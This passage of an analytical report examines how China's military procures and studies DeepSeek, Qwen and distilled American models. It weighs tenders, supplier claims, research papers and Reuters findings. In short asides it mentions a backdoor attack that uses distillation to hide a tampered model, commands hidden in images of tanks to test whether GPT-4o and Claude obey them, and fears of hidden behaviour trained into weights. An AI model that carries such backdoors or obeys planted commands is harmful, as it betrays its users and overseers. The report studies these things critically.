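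The laboratory may have wanted sixteen H100s so that it could retrain the larger model. At 16 bits, the two models' weights take up 204 gigabytes, which would fit on three H100s, since each normally has 80 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen have 1,280 gigabytes. By a common rule of thumb, full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. The laboratory could also have had many users or wanted to run simulations on the same machines. The United States has banned the export of H100s to China since 2022, and the notice does not establish that the laboratory ever received them.

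The August 2025 request shows that a notice can name a model that would do only part of the work. The unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key facts, answer questions and draft documents, all of which a language model does well. It also wanted the system to analyze flight paths and compare images. DeepSeek's main models at the time worked only with text, so the supplier would have needed other software for the images and probably for the flight paths. For those tasks, DeepSeek might only have turned a user's question into instructions for the other software.

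The same caution applies to a request for a command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles, which McFaul and Bresnick describe without giving a date. A language model could translate an officer's order into tasks for individual drones, but it's too slow to keep them from colliding. Another undated request, for a DeepSeek model to work with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems, is easier to take literally because these models already write persuasive text in many languages cheaply.

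By 2026, the military's buyers often treated the models as interchangeable. The servers for the command system had to support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek, while the medical project could use either. The May project asked for both, plus Kimi, from Moonshot AI, and the models of another Chinese company, MiniMax. All four families had to run on an internal network with no internet connection. The buyers planned to use them to write software and build AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

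If this is typical, no single Chinese developer could do much by refusing, because the buyer would use another company's model. But it may not be typical, because House staff chose these notices for a report about the spread of Chinese models, and notices with several famous names would have suited that purpose. The May document was also a request for comments, in which a buyer consults suppliers before deciding what to order, so it is further from a purchase than a tender is.

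The medical notice describes work that civilian hospitals also do, and CSET's method would have excluded it. Some of what counts as "military use of AI" is office work of this kind. Cheung and Lau found that government offices and companies across China installed DeepSeek during 2025, and military offices write much the same reports as they do.

### One cyber range or two

A cyber range is a closed computer network on which people practise attacking and defending systems. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a military unit in Anhui published a notice for one in March 2025, under the name "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". The supplier had to connect it to DeepSeek and other large models, and its functions were to include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

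The House report quotes the same two phrases from its notice of 10 July. The committees may have found a second cyber range or the Anhui one again. IANS gives neither a province nor a year for the notice. If IANS followed the usual newspaper convention of omitting the current year, the notice dates from July 2026, sixteen months after the Anhui notice and too late for McFaul and Bresnick to have seen it.

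Both notices may belong to the Anhui project. PLA units often announce an intention to buy before they invite bids, and CSET's collection includes both kinds of document. If so, the House notice dates from 2025, and an announcement that March followed by a tender in July would fit the PLA's usual pace. Alternatively, a different unit may have copied the Anhui requirements for its own range in 2026, which would be more significant because it would suggest that the idea had spread. The published details don't show which explanation is right, so the two notices are reliable evidence of only one project.

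The purpose of the range is also open to interpretation. McFaul and Bresnick read the Anhui notice as a sign that the PLA is exploring Chinese models for cyber operations, though they acknowledge that public data gives a limited view of the PLA's offensive abilities. A training range needs a convincing attacker even if all the trainees are defenders, and DeepSeek could simulate one. But a model that can attack a practice network well can probably help attack a real one. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

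### Buying a model that costs nothing

The PLA pays for the equipment and services needed to use DeepSeek or Qwen, not for the models themselves. A unit publishes its requirements, and companies known as integrators bid to meet them. The winner supplies servers, copies the model's weights onto them and connects the model to the unit's documents and existing software. If the contract requires it, the integrator also fine-tunes the model on the unit's data. If the network is isolated, someone must bring in the files and every later update on a disk.

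A PLA unit with a competent integrator could use an open model without the developer signing anything, receiving any money or even learning that the project exists. American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support on infrastructure in the United States. Both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said that they had never paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one.

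Many PLA requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. Probasco and colleagues note that some do not, and cite as evidence requests for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. But these requests don't show whether DeepSeek itself was eligible to bid, because an older integrator could have bid to install its model.

Hardware probably accounts for much of the money. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one from July 2025 for a server with Nvidia H20 chips. Many other documents in their collection require domestic technology. Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA increasingly used contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's chips. Reuters could not confirm the shift, but it did find PLA-linked demand for Huawei's chips.

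The best figures on who wins the contracts come from McFaul and colleagues' 2025 CSET study of award notices, whose totals appear in Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. The study covered 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won more than once. The researchers classed close to three-quarters of those 338 as newer suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry.

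Private firms make up three-quarters of the suppliers but may hold a much smaller share of the contracts, so the figures do not support Sun's conclusion that they do most of the delivering. The state-owned companies with the most awards were the electronics group CETC, the space group CASC and Norinco, all long-established Chinese arms producers. Cheung and Lau did find, however, that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. Sun's plausible explanation is that when every bidder can get the same model for free, the advantage goes to whoever can adapt and install it fastest.

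### Shanxi 100 Trust

Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology is the best-documented of these integrators. It has 266 employees and is based in Taiyuan, the capital of Shanxi province. Cheung and Lau describe it as the only wholly private company in a national programme to replace foreign computer products with Chinese ones. It is eligible for classified work and won one of the largest PLA contracts involving DeepSeek.

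100 Trust earns its money mainly from computing equipment that runs DeepSeek's free model. It builds its systems mostly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and advertises their Chinese components. Its customers include state-owned finance companies as well as the PLA and CASC. Cheung and Lau report defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (10 million renminbi is about $1.4 million), all for AI hardware.

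Cheung and Lau infer from these contracts that traditional suppliers cannot meet the PLA's demand. That may be right, but 100 Trust could also have won by offering a lower price or faster delivery than state companies able to do the same work.

According to Sun, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced on 8 February 2026 that 100 Trust had submitted falsified materials in a bid. The department banned the company, its legal representative and its bidding agent from all military procurement for a year.

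Sun takes the case as a sign that too few companies can meet the demand for military AI, which tempts bidders to exaggerate. A single penalty is thin support for such a broad claim, particularly as Sun also says that falsified bids are common in PLA procurement. Sun does not identify the bid, so we cannot tell whether it involved DeepSeek or whether any of the company's earlier systems were defective. The case does show that a supplier can hold a security clearance, win large contracts and still lie to its customer. Some of what such companies tell outsiders about their own products is therefore probably false.

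### How much the notices prove

Requests for AI are a small part of what the PLA buys, but it is hard to say how small. Cheung and Lau put the platform's output at around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, it would have published about 18 million in the two years that Probasco and colleagues studied, and their 9,000 AI-related requests would be one in 2,000. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, relies on just over 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020, which the platform would publish in 34 days at the same rate. If Datenna's collection were complete, AI-related requests would be about 3 percent of the total, about sixty times the share implied by the daily figure.

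The totals may differ because Cheung and Lau counted every correction and price inquiry, or because Datenna gathers only certain kinds of record. Search terms also affect the totals. Datenna flagged 1,617 tenders by looking for two Chinese words that mean "smart" and "intelligence", while CSET's broader search found more than five times as many requests in a shorter period. None of these totals is a good measure of how important AI is to the PLA, and a rise in notices that name DeepSeek could partly reflect how fashionable the name is.

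The four searches also overlap. All of them rely on documents that the PLA chose to publish, Jamestown gave its report to Reuters in advance, and the House committees drew on public research as well as their own inquiries. Their agreement that the PLA wants DeepSeek is therefore weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. It's still convincing, because Reuters itself saw a dozen such tenders and CSET quotes specific requirements from several others.

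Most of the organisations involved also want something from their readers. McFaul and Bresnick published their article two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills on chip exports to China, and its title makes their position clear. Moolenaar and Garbarino asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek eleven months before their report appeared, and in the report they urge Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. The House Homeland Security Committee text also has a classified annex, which the public cannot check. These interests affect which notices reach the public and how strongly people describe them, though they are no reason to think that anyone invented a notice.

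McFaul and Bresnick write at one point that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases", but their evidence consists of requests. Elsewhere they use the more accurate word "experimenting" and acknowledge that public documents do not allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Probasco and colleagues are more careful throughout and leave open whether any of the requests led to a working system.

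There is little evidence that suppliers delivered what the notices asked for. Haver judges that the PLA is probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but bases this on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek model for analysing public sources. Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products in the documents it reviewed.

The small budgets and short deadlines in CSET's collection could mean that units are running cheap trials that mostly produce nothing useful. Or units may be getting useful tools quickly because someone else has already paid for the expensive part, training the model. Follow-up orders would help show which is happening, since a unit that pays for maintenance or a second installation has presumably found some use for the first. Sun therefore suggests tracking repeat awards and verified delivery records. That will become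 harder if Beijing restricts access to the procurement platform, as it has already done with company registers and court records.

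## Military research built on DeepSeek and Qwen, and why the base model changed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within four weeks a Chinese arms maker was exhibiting a vehicle that supposedly ran on DeepSeek's models. Papers, patents and announcements since then describe DeepSeek or Qwen driving vehicles, directing drones, planning battles and reading military news. Most of them either propose a system or make claims that outsiders cannot check. The tool with the best published evidence does one of the most routine jobs, extracting the names of people, places and weapons from news reports.

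### The P60 vehicle

According to the Reuters story in TechCentral, Norinco's P60 is a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can do combat-support work on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Asia Times traced the DeepSeek claim to Landship, a self-driving software company, which announced on 27 February 2025 that it had deployed DeepSeek in the P60. The vehicle had just appeared at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, where Norinco displayed it as the CS/VP16B.

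Landship says the P60 combines the company's civilian self-driving software with DeepSeek's language models. The self-driving software could therefore do all of the driving, and the language model might only turn a spoken order into a destination.

The model may not have done even that much in February. Landship's *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), a white paper on military uses of DeepSeek, ends with a research plan whose first date is March 2025. The plan starts with getting R1 to run on Huawei's computer for self-driving vehicles, followed later by a demonstration of off-road driving. The white paper lists these dates under a heading that identifies them as Landship's, though Asia Times presents them as Huawei's goals. The vehicle in Abu Dhabi probably contained an early trial of DeepSeek at most.

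The plan also set targets of five results a second for R1 and one a second for Janus-Pro 7B, a small DeepSeek model that can interpret images. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle would travel nearly 3 metres between R1's results and almost 14 metres between Janus-Pro's, so faster software would have to steer it around rocks. The full R1 is also too big for a vehicle to carry, so one without a link to a server would need a much smaller distilled version.

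The rest of the white paper proposes uses for DeepSeek in drones, unmanned ships, radio jamming, cyber defence and training, but gives no test results. Landship also wrongly says that DeepSeek keeps learning from new battlefield data and updates its own parameters. The weights of a downloaded model stay the same until someone trains it again. The last pages invite partners to get in touch, and the document is best read as an advertisement. Norinco and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military uses of AI.

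### What military and defence researchers wrote

NUDT belongs to the PLA, so its papers are better evidence of military thinking than a supplier's brochure. Cheung and Lau describe two from 2025. Researchers at NUDT's College of Information and Communication wrote about using DeepSeek to improve command. A group at its College of Electronic Countermeasures wrote about "electromagnetic situation awareness", which means knowing who is transmitting, from where and on what frequencies. It expects DeepSeek to combine radar, satellite and drone data so that commanders can change tactics and choose countermeasures sooner. The titles refer to "prospects" and "future development", which suggests that the papers discuss what DeepSeek might do, not a working system.

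Both groups presented their papers at the China Command and Control Conference. The current president of the society that runs the conference is a PLA air force unit, according to 王, 謝 and 吳 (2025) in *2025 中共政軍發展評估報告*, a yearbook from Taiwan's defence ministry think tank. The society also runs a military technology fair alongside the conference, and about 500 private companies exhibited at the fair in 2025. An audience of military buyers and their suppliers was likely to welcome a paper praising the most famous Chinese model of the year.

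Cheung and Lau cite a paper on military command that claims DeepSeek's design uses about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class models, at equal accuracy. OpenAI has never published the energy it used to train GPT-4, so the comparison must rest on an estimate. Any saving also went to DeepSeek rather than the PLA, which downloads the model already trained. The figure doesn't show how much power the model would need to run on a drone or a vehicle at the front.

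A paper on drone combat in the journal *Aerospace Technology* claims that DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but if the comparison refers to V3 or R1, which each have 671 billion parameters, GPT-4 would have about 5.4 trillion. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, V3 and R1 are far too big for a small drone. A distilled version might fit but would be far less capable than the full model. Cheung and Lau do not give the three authors' affiliations, so the paper may not be military research.

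In May 2025 a senior aircraft designer at AVIC, the state company whose researchers had used Llama 2 for radar jamming, told a Chinese news service that the design team was using DeepSeek. The designer headed the science and technology committee at AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, and was in a position to know. But the designer praised DeepSeek's potential to provide new research methods, and "using" could mean anything from searching technical literature to writing simulation code. Cheung and Lau also count AVIC's Chengdu design institute among DeepSeek's supporters, citing a June 2025 paper on decision-making in drone swarms, though the paper's title refers only to large language models in general.

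In 2025, Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" targets, a military term for drones and light aircraft. A language model could plausibly assign drones to targets, but the Reuters report in TechCentral includes no test results.

### Picking weapons out of news reports

*A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, published in a Chinese electronics journal, gives the clearest description of Qwen and DeepSeek in a military task. Named entity recognition means finding the people, organisations, places and similar items in a text. The researchers wanted a small model to read a news report and list those items, along with any dates and weapons. The model also had to record the number and condition of each weapon, such as three helicopters ready to fly and two awaiting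 maintenance.

The researchers fine-tuned general models on 10,426 labelled examples and then added retrieval, which looks up relevant database entries and gives them to the model with the text. One database holds the coordinates of fixed targets and the number of the unit stationed at each. Another lists ships by hull number, home port and parent unit. A third records which equipment belongs to which military formation.

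The team tested the method on 1,000 texts against three older techniques. In the results, precision is the share of extracted items that were correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the method found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Measure | Language model with fine-tuning and retrieval | UIE | BERT-CRF | BiLSTM-CRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 83.2 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 54.5 |
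| Precision | 95.8 | 70.4 | 75.2 | 55.7 |
| Recall | 73.5 | 73.8 | 72.1 | 53.2 |

The new method rarely extracted anything wrong, but it missed about a quarter of what it should have found, which was no better than UIE. It was especially poor at finding people, identifying 43 percent of them, while UIE identified 94 percent. It did better than the older methods on weapons, with an F1 score of 75.5 compared with 65.9 for the best of them. These scores are much better evidence than ChatBIT's word-overlap scores because they are based on counts of right and wrong items.

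Removing the fine-tuning lowered F1 from 83.2 to 73.5. Removing the retrieval lowered it to 68.5, below BERT-CRF's score, so the databases mattered more than the fine-tuning. Alibaba and DeepSeek supplied neither the databases nor the labelled examples, so the team's own work accounts for much of the result.

The paper includes sample answers from three fine-tuned models, which it labels "Qwen2.5B", "DeepSeek7B" and "DeepSeek8B". Given a passage about an American operation near Baghdad, the Qwen version dropped the designations AH-64 and M1A2 from the weapons' names and missed US Central Command. "DeepSeek8B" got all of these right. One passage isn't enough to rank the models, and the labels are ambiguous. DeepSeek has released one 8-billion-parameter model made from Llama and another made from Qwen, so "DeepSeek8B", which gave the best answer, may be based on Meta's model.

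The English abstract calls the field "military intelligence", while the Chinese one calls it "open-source information". The databases of ships and bases fit the English description. The paper is evidence that Chinese researchers have adapted these models to a military task. It is weaker evidence that the military did so itself, because a military subject does not show that the authors belong to the PLA.

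### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Reuters could not verify the claim.

GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), which relays an account from the university's website, describes a different task, in which a team under Professor Fu Yanfang used AI to generate the scenarios. Generating a scenario means setting the starting conditions of a battle, such as the terrain, the forces and the order of events. Assessing it means working out who would win and why, which is usually much harder. The article also wrongly counts the university among the Seven Sons.

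The arithmetic is simple:

- time per scenario: 48 seconds ÷ 10,000 = 4.8 milliseconds
- claimed gain in speed: 172,800 seconds ÷ 48 seconds = 3,600 times

The 48-hour figure for human planners is implausible if it covers all 10,000 scenarios, because it leaves about 17 seconds for each, too little to plan a battle. GMT8 Press' wording could also mean that a commander needs 48 hours for a single scenario. The gain per scenario would then be 36 million times, but only because the comparison treats a carefully prepared plan as equivalent to one of 10,000 automatic variations.

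A language model cannot write a scenario in 4.8 milliseconds. It produces text one token at a time, and each token takes 20 milliseconds at a typical speed of 50 tokens a second. A server can answer many requests at once, so the average time per scenario could be much shorter than the time each one takes. But producing 10,000 scenarios of 1,000 tokens each in 48 seconds would require about 208,000 tokens a second. If one server produced 10,000 tokens a second in total, the team would need 21 servers, which is possible but expensive for generating similar scenarios.

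More likely, the model did a small part of the work and ordinary software did the rest. The model could write one template and suggest ten options each for the weather, the enemy's strength, the starting positions and the route of attack. A simple program could then produce all 10,000 combinations almost instantly. *An Automated Generation Method for Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work in a similar way. The language model splits a written scenario into parts and extracts the details, and a search program matches them to stored templates. The system then generates the segments in parallel, and the model joins them.

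If the Xi'an system did assess the scenarios, the model probably did not read them one by one. A short scoring formula could rate each in a few milliseconds. Professor Fu's team also worked with companies on a simulator based on AFSIM. According to CSIAC's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, American defence organisations commonly use AFSIM to model weapons and simulate conflicts, and an American laboratory has also worked on adding language models to it. The Xi'an team's speed would be more impressive if experienced officers had judged the results, or if the researchers had shown how many of the 10,000 scenarios differed meaningfully.

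### Doubts inside the PLA

PLA authors have also criticised DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau report that experts at the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and the "more compact" V3 better suited to them. But the two models are the same size, with 671 billion parameters each, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base version. Each model uses only about 37 billion parameters per token, which saves computation, but the machine still has to hold all 671 billion in memory.

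The authors may have been thinking of speed, since R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. If V3 answers in 300 tokens and R1 uses 3,000, R1 takes roughly ten times as long on the same machine. V3 would then be the better choice when time is short, but neither model fits on a small drone. Cheung and Lau may also have introduced the mistake when they summarised the Chinese text. In either case, the claim is not evidence that anyone at the academy had tried to install the models.

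The other complaints are more persuasive. V3 reportedly reasons less deeply than R1 and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. They also complained that tests used too few cases to support firm conclusions, a criticism that applies to much of the praise as well.

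Some PLA analysts worry that using open models could expose code, leak data and let an adversary manipulate the model. An enemy can download the same weights and search for inputs that mislead the model. The NUDT paper on command recommends security measures, including watermarks, which help trace where material came from, and multifactor authentication, which checks who is logging in. These measures would help against leaks and intruders but would not stop the model from choosing the wrong target.

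Similar doubts predate DeepSeek's success. Haver cites a February 2024 article in which Academy of Military Science researchers warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control. In August 2024 the PLA's official newspaper compared large models to encyclopedias, which contain only what was in their training data and cannot replace fresh intelligence. Choosing a Chinese model solves neither problem. Landship, despite its commercial interest, also warned that commanders would struggle to trust decisions they could not explain and that bad weather or jamming might make the system fail.

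### Reasons for leaving Llama

The order in which suppliers adopted Chinese models rules out some explanations for the change of base model. Yuanting, known in English as DataExa, makes Tianji, the military model that Gao and colleagues described as a mixture of Chinese and foreign base models. Haver found that DataExa's development platform included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM in October 2023. A video from the following month shows Tianji's intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM. In September 2024 the company applied for a patent on fine-tuning Qwen to make a military model, and 王 and colleagues list a 2025 product built around DeepSeek-R1.

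Another supplier, TRS, says it adopted a DeepSeek model in April 2024, nine months before R1. Its 2024 annual report suggests that NUDT and the PLA's National Defense University use the intelligence version of its product. Both companies were therefore using Chinese models before the ChatBIT story broke in November 2024. Meta's objections may have encouraged others to switch, but they cannot explain these choices.

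Language is a more plausible reason. Llama 2's training text was overwhelmingly English, and the model broke many Chinese characters into several tokens, which made Chinese text slower to process. A laboratory working with Chinese reports therefore had good reason to prefer Qwen or ChatGLM. The advantage shrinks when researchers fine-tune a newer Llama for a narrow task. Hou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity named entity recognition method based on large language model linking*, used LoRA to adapt several small models to extract facts about cyberattacks. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 88.0, compared with 88.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 86.8 for the Chinese GLM4-9B. Before fine-tuning, all three had scored between 39 and 46. The examples they print are in English, though, so the test may make Llama look better than it would on Chinese text.

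PLA authors and suppliers often mention cost. Landship stresses that DeepSeek cost several times less to train than its foreign competitors. Training cost is irrelevant to anyone choosing between DeepSeek and Llama, since both are free to download. The full DeepSeek models also need far more memory than a small Llama. For most of the laboratories in these documents, a Qwen model with 7 or 32 billion parameters would be cheaper.

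Cheung and Lau report that PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on Huawei's chips. China Unicom's tests support this, since they ran a compressed R1 on a single server with Huawei's Ascend processors. But military researchers still use American hardware. Reuters counted 35 patent applications over two years in which academics at NUDT and the Seven Sons referred to Nvidia's A100. The same institutions filed 15 AI-related patents that mentioned Ascend. Ascend hardware gives engineers a reason to prefer well-supported Chinese models, but they could also adapt Llama to run on it.

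The political reason for the change is "algorithmic sovereignty", which Reuters explains as reducing dependence on Western technology while strengthening control over critical digital infrastructure. The practical concern is that Meta could stop releasing new Llama models, though it cannot withdraw those the PLA already has, and that a foreign developer could in theory train hidden behaviour into the weights. Some of the distrust is ideological. Haver cites police academics, who are outside the PLA, warning in 2024 that ChatGPT might carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Haver also sees a risk in domestic models, because analysts who rely on a model trained to follow the Party's line may become less objective.

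It is hard to tell how much sovereignty matters to the people who choose the models. Officials and PLA authors have good reason to present any use of DeepSeek as a national achievement, even when engineers chose it for convenience. The laboratory that asked for Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B" in a May 2025 purchasing notice wanted to run them on sixteen Nvidia H100s, so independence from American technology was evidently not its main concern.

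### Developers elsewhere made the same move

A simpler explanation is that Llama lost ground to Qwen everywhere. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any model family, and was also the most downloaded. Chinese developers kept publishing capable models in many sizes, while Meta's smallest Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, had 109 billion parameters. By late that year, there were reports that Meta might keep its next flagship model closed.

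The best comparison comes from South Korea, an American ally. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, worked with researchers from Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, to build a defence model from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained it further on about 107 million tokens of American military doctrine and government documents, then fine-tuned it on 255,000 questions and answers, mixed with general examples to preserve its other abilities. Finally, they trained it to prefer better answers. Neither skill in Chinese nor loyalty to Beijing explains why South Korean defence researchers would choose Qwen for a model trained on American doctrine.

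This doesn't rule out political reasons in China. Qwen's worldwide popularity explains why a small laboratory would choose it for fine-tuning, but it explains less well why military buyers asked for DeepSeek so much more often. R1's fame and official approval probably influenced those buyers more. The two families also tend to serve different purposes, since a laboratory can retrain a small Qwen cheaply, while an office that wants a ready-made assistant may prefer the full DeepSeek. A researcher at NUDT who used Llama 2 in 2024 and Qwen in 2026 may simply have switched for the same reasons as a civilian researcher in Seoul.

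### How far the change has gone

Measuring the shift properly would require counting the base models used in the full texts of comparable military papers or patents from each year, and the published figures fall well short of that. Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry purchasing documents up to late May 2025, including repeated references to the same documents. The earliest was from February, and there were significantly fewer references to ChatGLM or Qwen. The sudden rise is good evidence that DeepSeek became popular quickly, but it doesn't show that Llama declined, because researchers who download Llama for an experiment have no reason to mention it in a purchasing notice.

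The documents from 2024 are also a poor baseline for measuring the shift, since many of them already mentioned Chinese models. In September 2024 the Academy of Military Science's Systems Engineering Institute filed a patent application on summarising intelligence that mentions three versions of Llama alongside ChatGLM, Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen-VL. An analyst could count that application as evidence of either Llama use or Chinese model use. The well-known Llama papers came to light partly because people were looking for American technology in Chinese military research, and by 2025 the same people were looking for DeepSeek.

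Llama was still an ordinary research tool in China seven months after DeepSeek released R1. Hou and colleagues submitted their cybersecurity paper in August 2025 and published it in July 2026. Their final system combined Llama 3.1 with other models. The paper does not appear to be military research, but military laboratories can download Llama as easily as civilian ones.

Some of the apparent move away from Llama is only a change of name. Luong lists Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 as the foundations of R1, which is true of the distilled versions but not of the full R1, which was built on V3. The largest distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is a retrained Llama that keeps the original's design and most of what it learned in Meta's training, so a PLA laboratory that installs "DeepSeek-70B" is probably still running a modified American model.

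## Training military models on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic systems

Chinese military researchers could build on Llama directly because Meta published its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models or sell access to them in China. Chinese military researchers have still used these models through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs and does not require its weights. Haver judged in 2025 that the foreign models the PLA had adapted very likely included some from OpenAI. The best evidence is a July 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents.

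### How Reuters and Jamestown found the cases

Sunny Cheung, who also wrote the Jamestown report on ChatBIT, analysed more than 60 of the documents and shared the collection with Reuters. Reuters checked the papers and added about two dozen military-linked cases of its own. Neither Reuters nor *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) explains how the documents were chosen or how many others the search found, so the total can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

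The total also covers distillation in general, so many of the documents may not involve American models. Together, Reuters and Cheung identify four studies that trained a model on the outputs of American models. Only one has authors who all belong to the PLA. A second comes from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. The other two are from the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, and Guizhou Minzu University, a civilian institution.

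Some of Cheung's other examples concern different problems. Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as a case of researchers hiding a model's origins, but its title and Cheung's own endnote describe a backdoor attack, in which someone plants hidden behaviour in a model that several parties are training together. The attack uses distillation to make the tampered model look normal, not to copy an American one. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships to see whether GPT-4o and Claude would obey them. This was a security test and produced no new model.

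Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish such work one to two years after the experiments, so the papers mostly reflect the American models of 2023 and 2024. Cheung concludes that they show the minimum of what China can do now. That is a reasonable judgement about skill, but dependence on American models could have fallen, because from 2025 the same laboratories could train their models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which is free to use.

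### Unit 96941 and its code summaries

*Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu et al., 2025) describes training an open-source model with 350 million parameters on example outputs from GPT-3.5. You, Liu and colleagues give their affiliation as PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. The model writes one-sentence descriptions of what a piece of software does, which help programmers find their way around a large program without reading all of it. They note that ChatGPT writes good summaries, but that programmers have to send their code to an untrusted third party to get them, which many organisations cannot accept. At 16 bits, a model with 350 million parameters takes up 0.7 gigabytes and would run on almost any office computer.

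Reuters' account of the project seems to contradict itself. It reports that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, but also that the researchers thought outside models unsuitable for classified information. GPT-3.5 could not have summarised the code unless the unit shared it. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated the more alarming claim, that the unit had used GPT-3.5 on sensitive military code, and went further by calling Unit 96941 the PLA's main cyberwarfare group.

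*Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), a paper from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, suggests what really happened. Su and McMillan had the same worry about sending private code to OpenAI. They asked GPT-3.5 to describe 2.15 million methods (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from open-source Java software, then trained a 350-million-parameter model on the answers. Users can run that model on private code without sending the code anywhere.

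The abstract by You and colleagues follows the Notre Dame abstract almost sentence for sentence, including the size of the model, and does not mention classified code. According to Cheung, the PLA team also found no significant difference between their model and GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or concision, which is Su and McMillan's main result on the same three measures. GPT-3.5 therefore probably summarised harmless public code, and the small model trained on those summaries was meant to summarise secret code later, on a closed network.

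The unit may never have contacted OpenAI, because Su and McMillan published GPT-3.5's summaries and their own code for anyone to download. If the unit downloaded the summaries, OpenAI could not have stopped the project by denying the PLA access. The "domestic" model in Reuters' account may not be Chinese, since the Notre Dame team's base model is also public and has a matching number of parameters. The close resemblance between the papers makes it hard to tell how much of the work the unit did itself.

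Unit 96941's role is also unclear. Reuters describes it as a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because the PLA gives that force the cover numbers beginning with 96. A unit of either kind would have plenty of poorly documented software.

### What passes to the smaller model

A customer of a closed model receives only text, so the smaller model, called the student, has to learn from examples of the larger teacher's work, in this case pairs of a Java method and its summary. During training, the student predicts the teacher's summary one token at a time, and the training software penalises it for giving the teacher's actual choice a low probability. For one summary, the penalty is

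L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the code, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's summary, and p is the probability the student gave that token. If the student gave it a 10 percent chance, the penalty is 2.30, and at 90 percent the penalty falls to 0.11. After millions of small corrections, the student writes summaries much as the teacher would, but it has learned none of the teacher's other abilities.

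Su and McMillan measured the effect of the number of examples and the size of the student. Their METEOR scores compare the student's wording with GPT-3.5's and give partial credit for similar words:

| Examples from GPT-3.5 | Student with 350 million parameters | Student with 15.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 40.7 | 44.8 |
| 620,000 | 41.6 | 45.6 |
| 1.25 million | 42.6 | 46.4 |
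| 2.15 million | 44.8 | Not tested |

Trained on about thirteen times as many examples, the small student model matched one 44 times its size. Its training took ten and a half hours on a workstation graphics card. Extra examples did not help below a certain model size, though, and a student with 38 million parameters scored worse with 2.15 million examples than with 170,000.

Fifteen programmers then compared the 350-million-parameter student with GPT-3.5 on 450 methods. They preferred GPT-3.5's summary 52 percent of the time and the student's 46 percent. The result is close for a model small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, but the test covered only one-sentence descriptions of Java. Su and McMillan warn that small models trained to copy everything ChatGPT does tend to fail on requests unlike their training examples. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, made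 the same point to Reuters, saying that distillation transfers selected capabilities and is "not achieving independence from frontier AI".

The student model can also learn the teacher model's mistakes. In an earlier test, the programmers rated about 90 percent of GPT-3.5's summaries as accurate, so perhaps one training example in ten was wrong. Even so, GPT-3.5 was more accurate than the people who wrote the software, whose comments were accurate 74 percent of the time. This helps explain why a laboratory would want a commercial model's outputs even if it had plenty of human-written examples.

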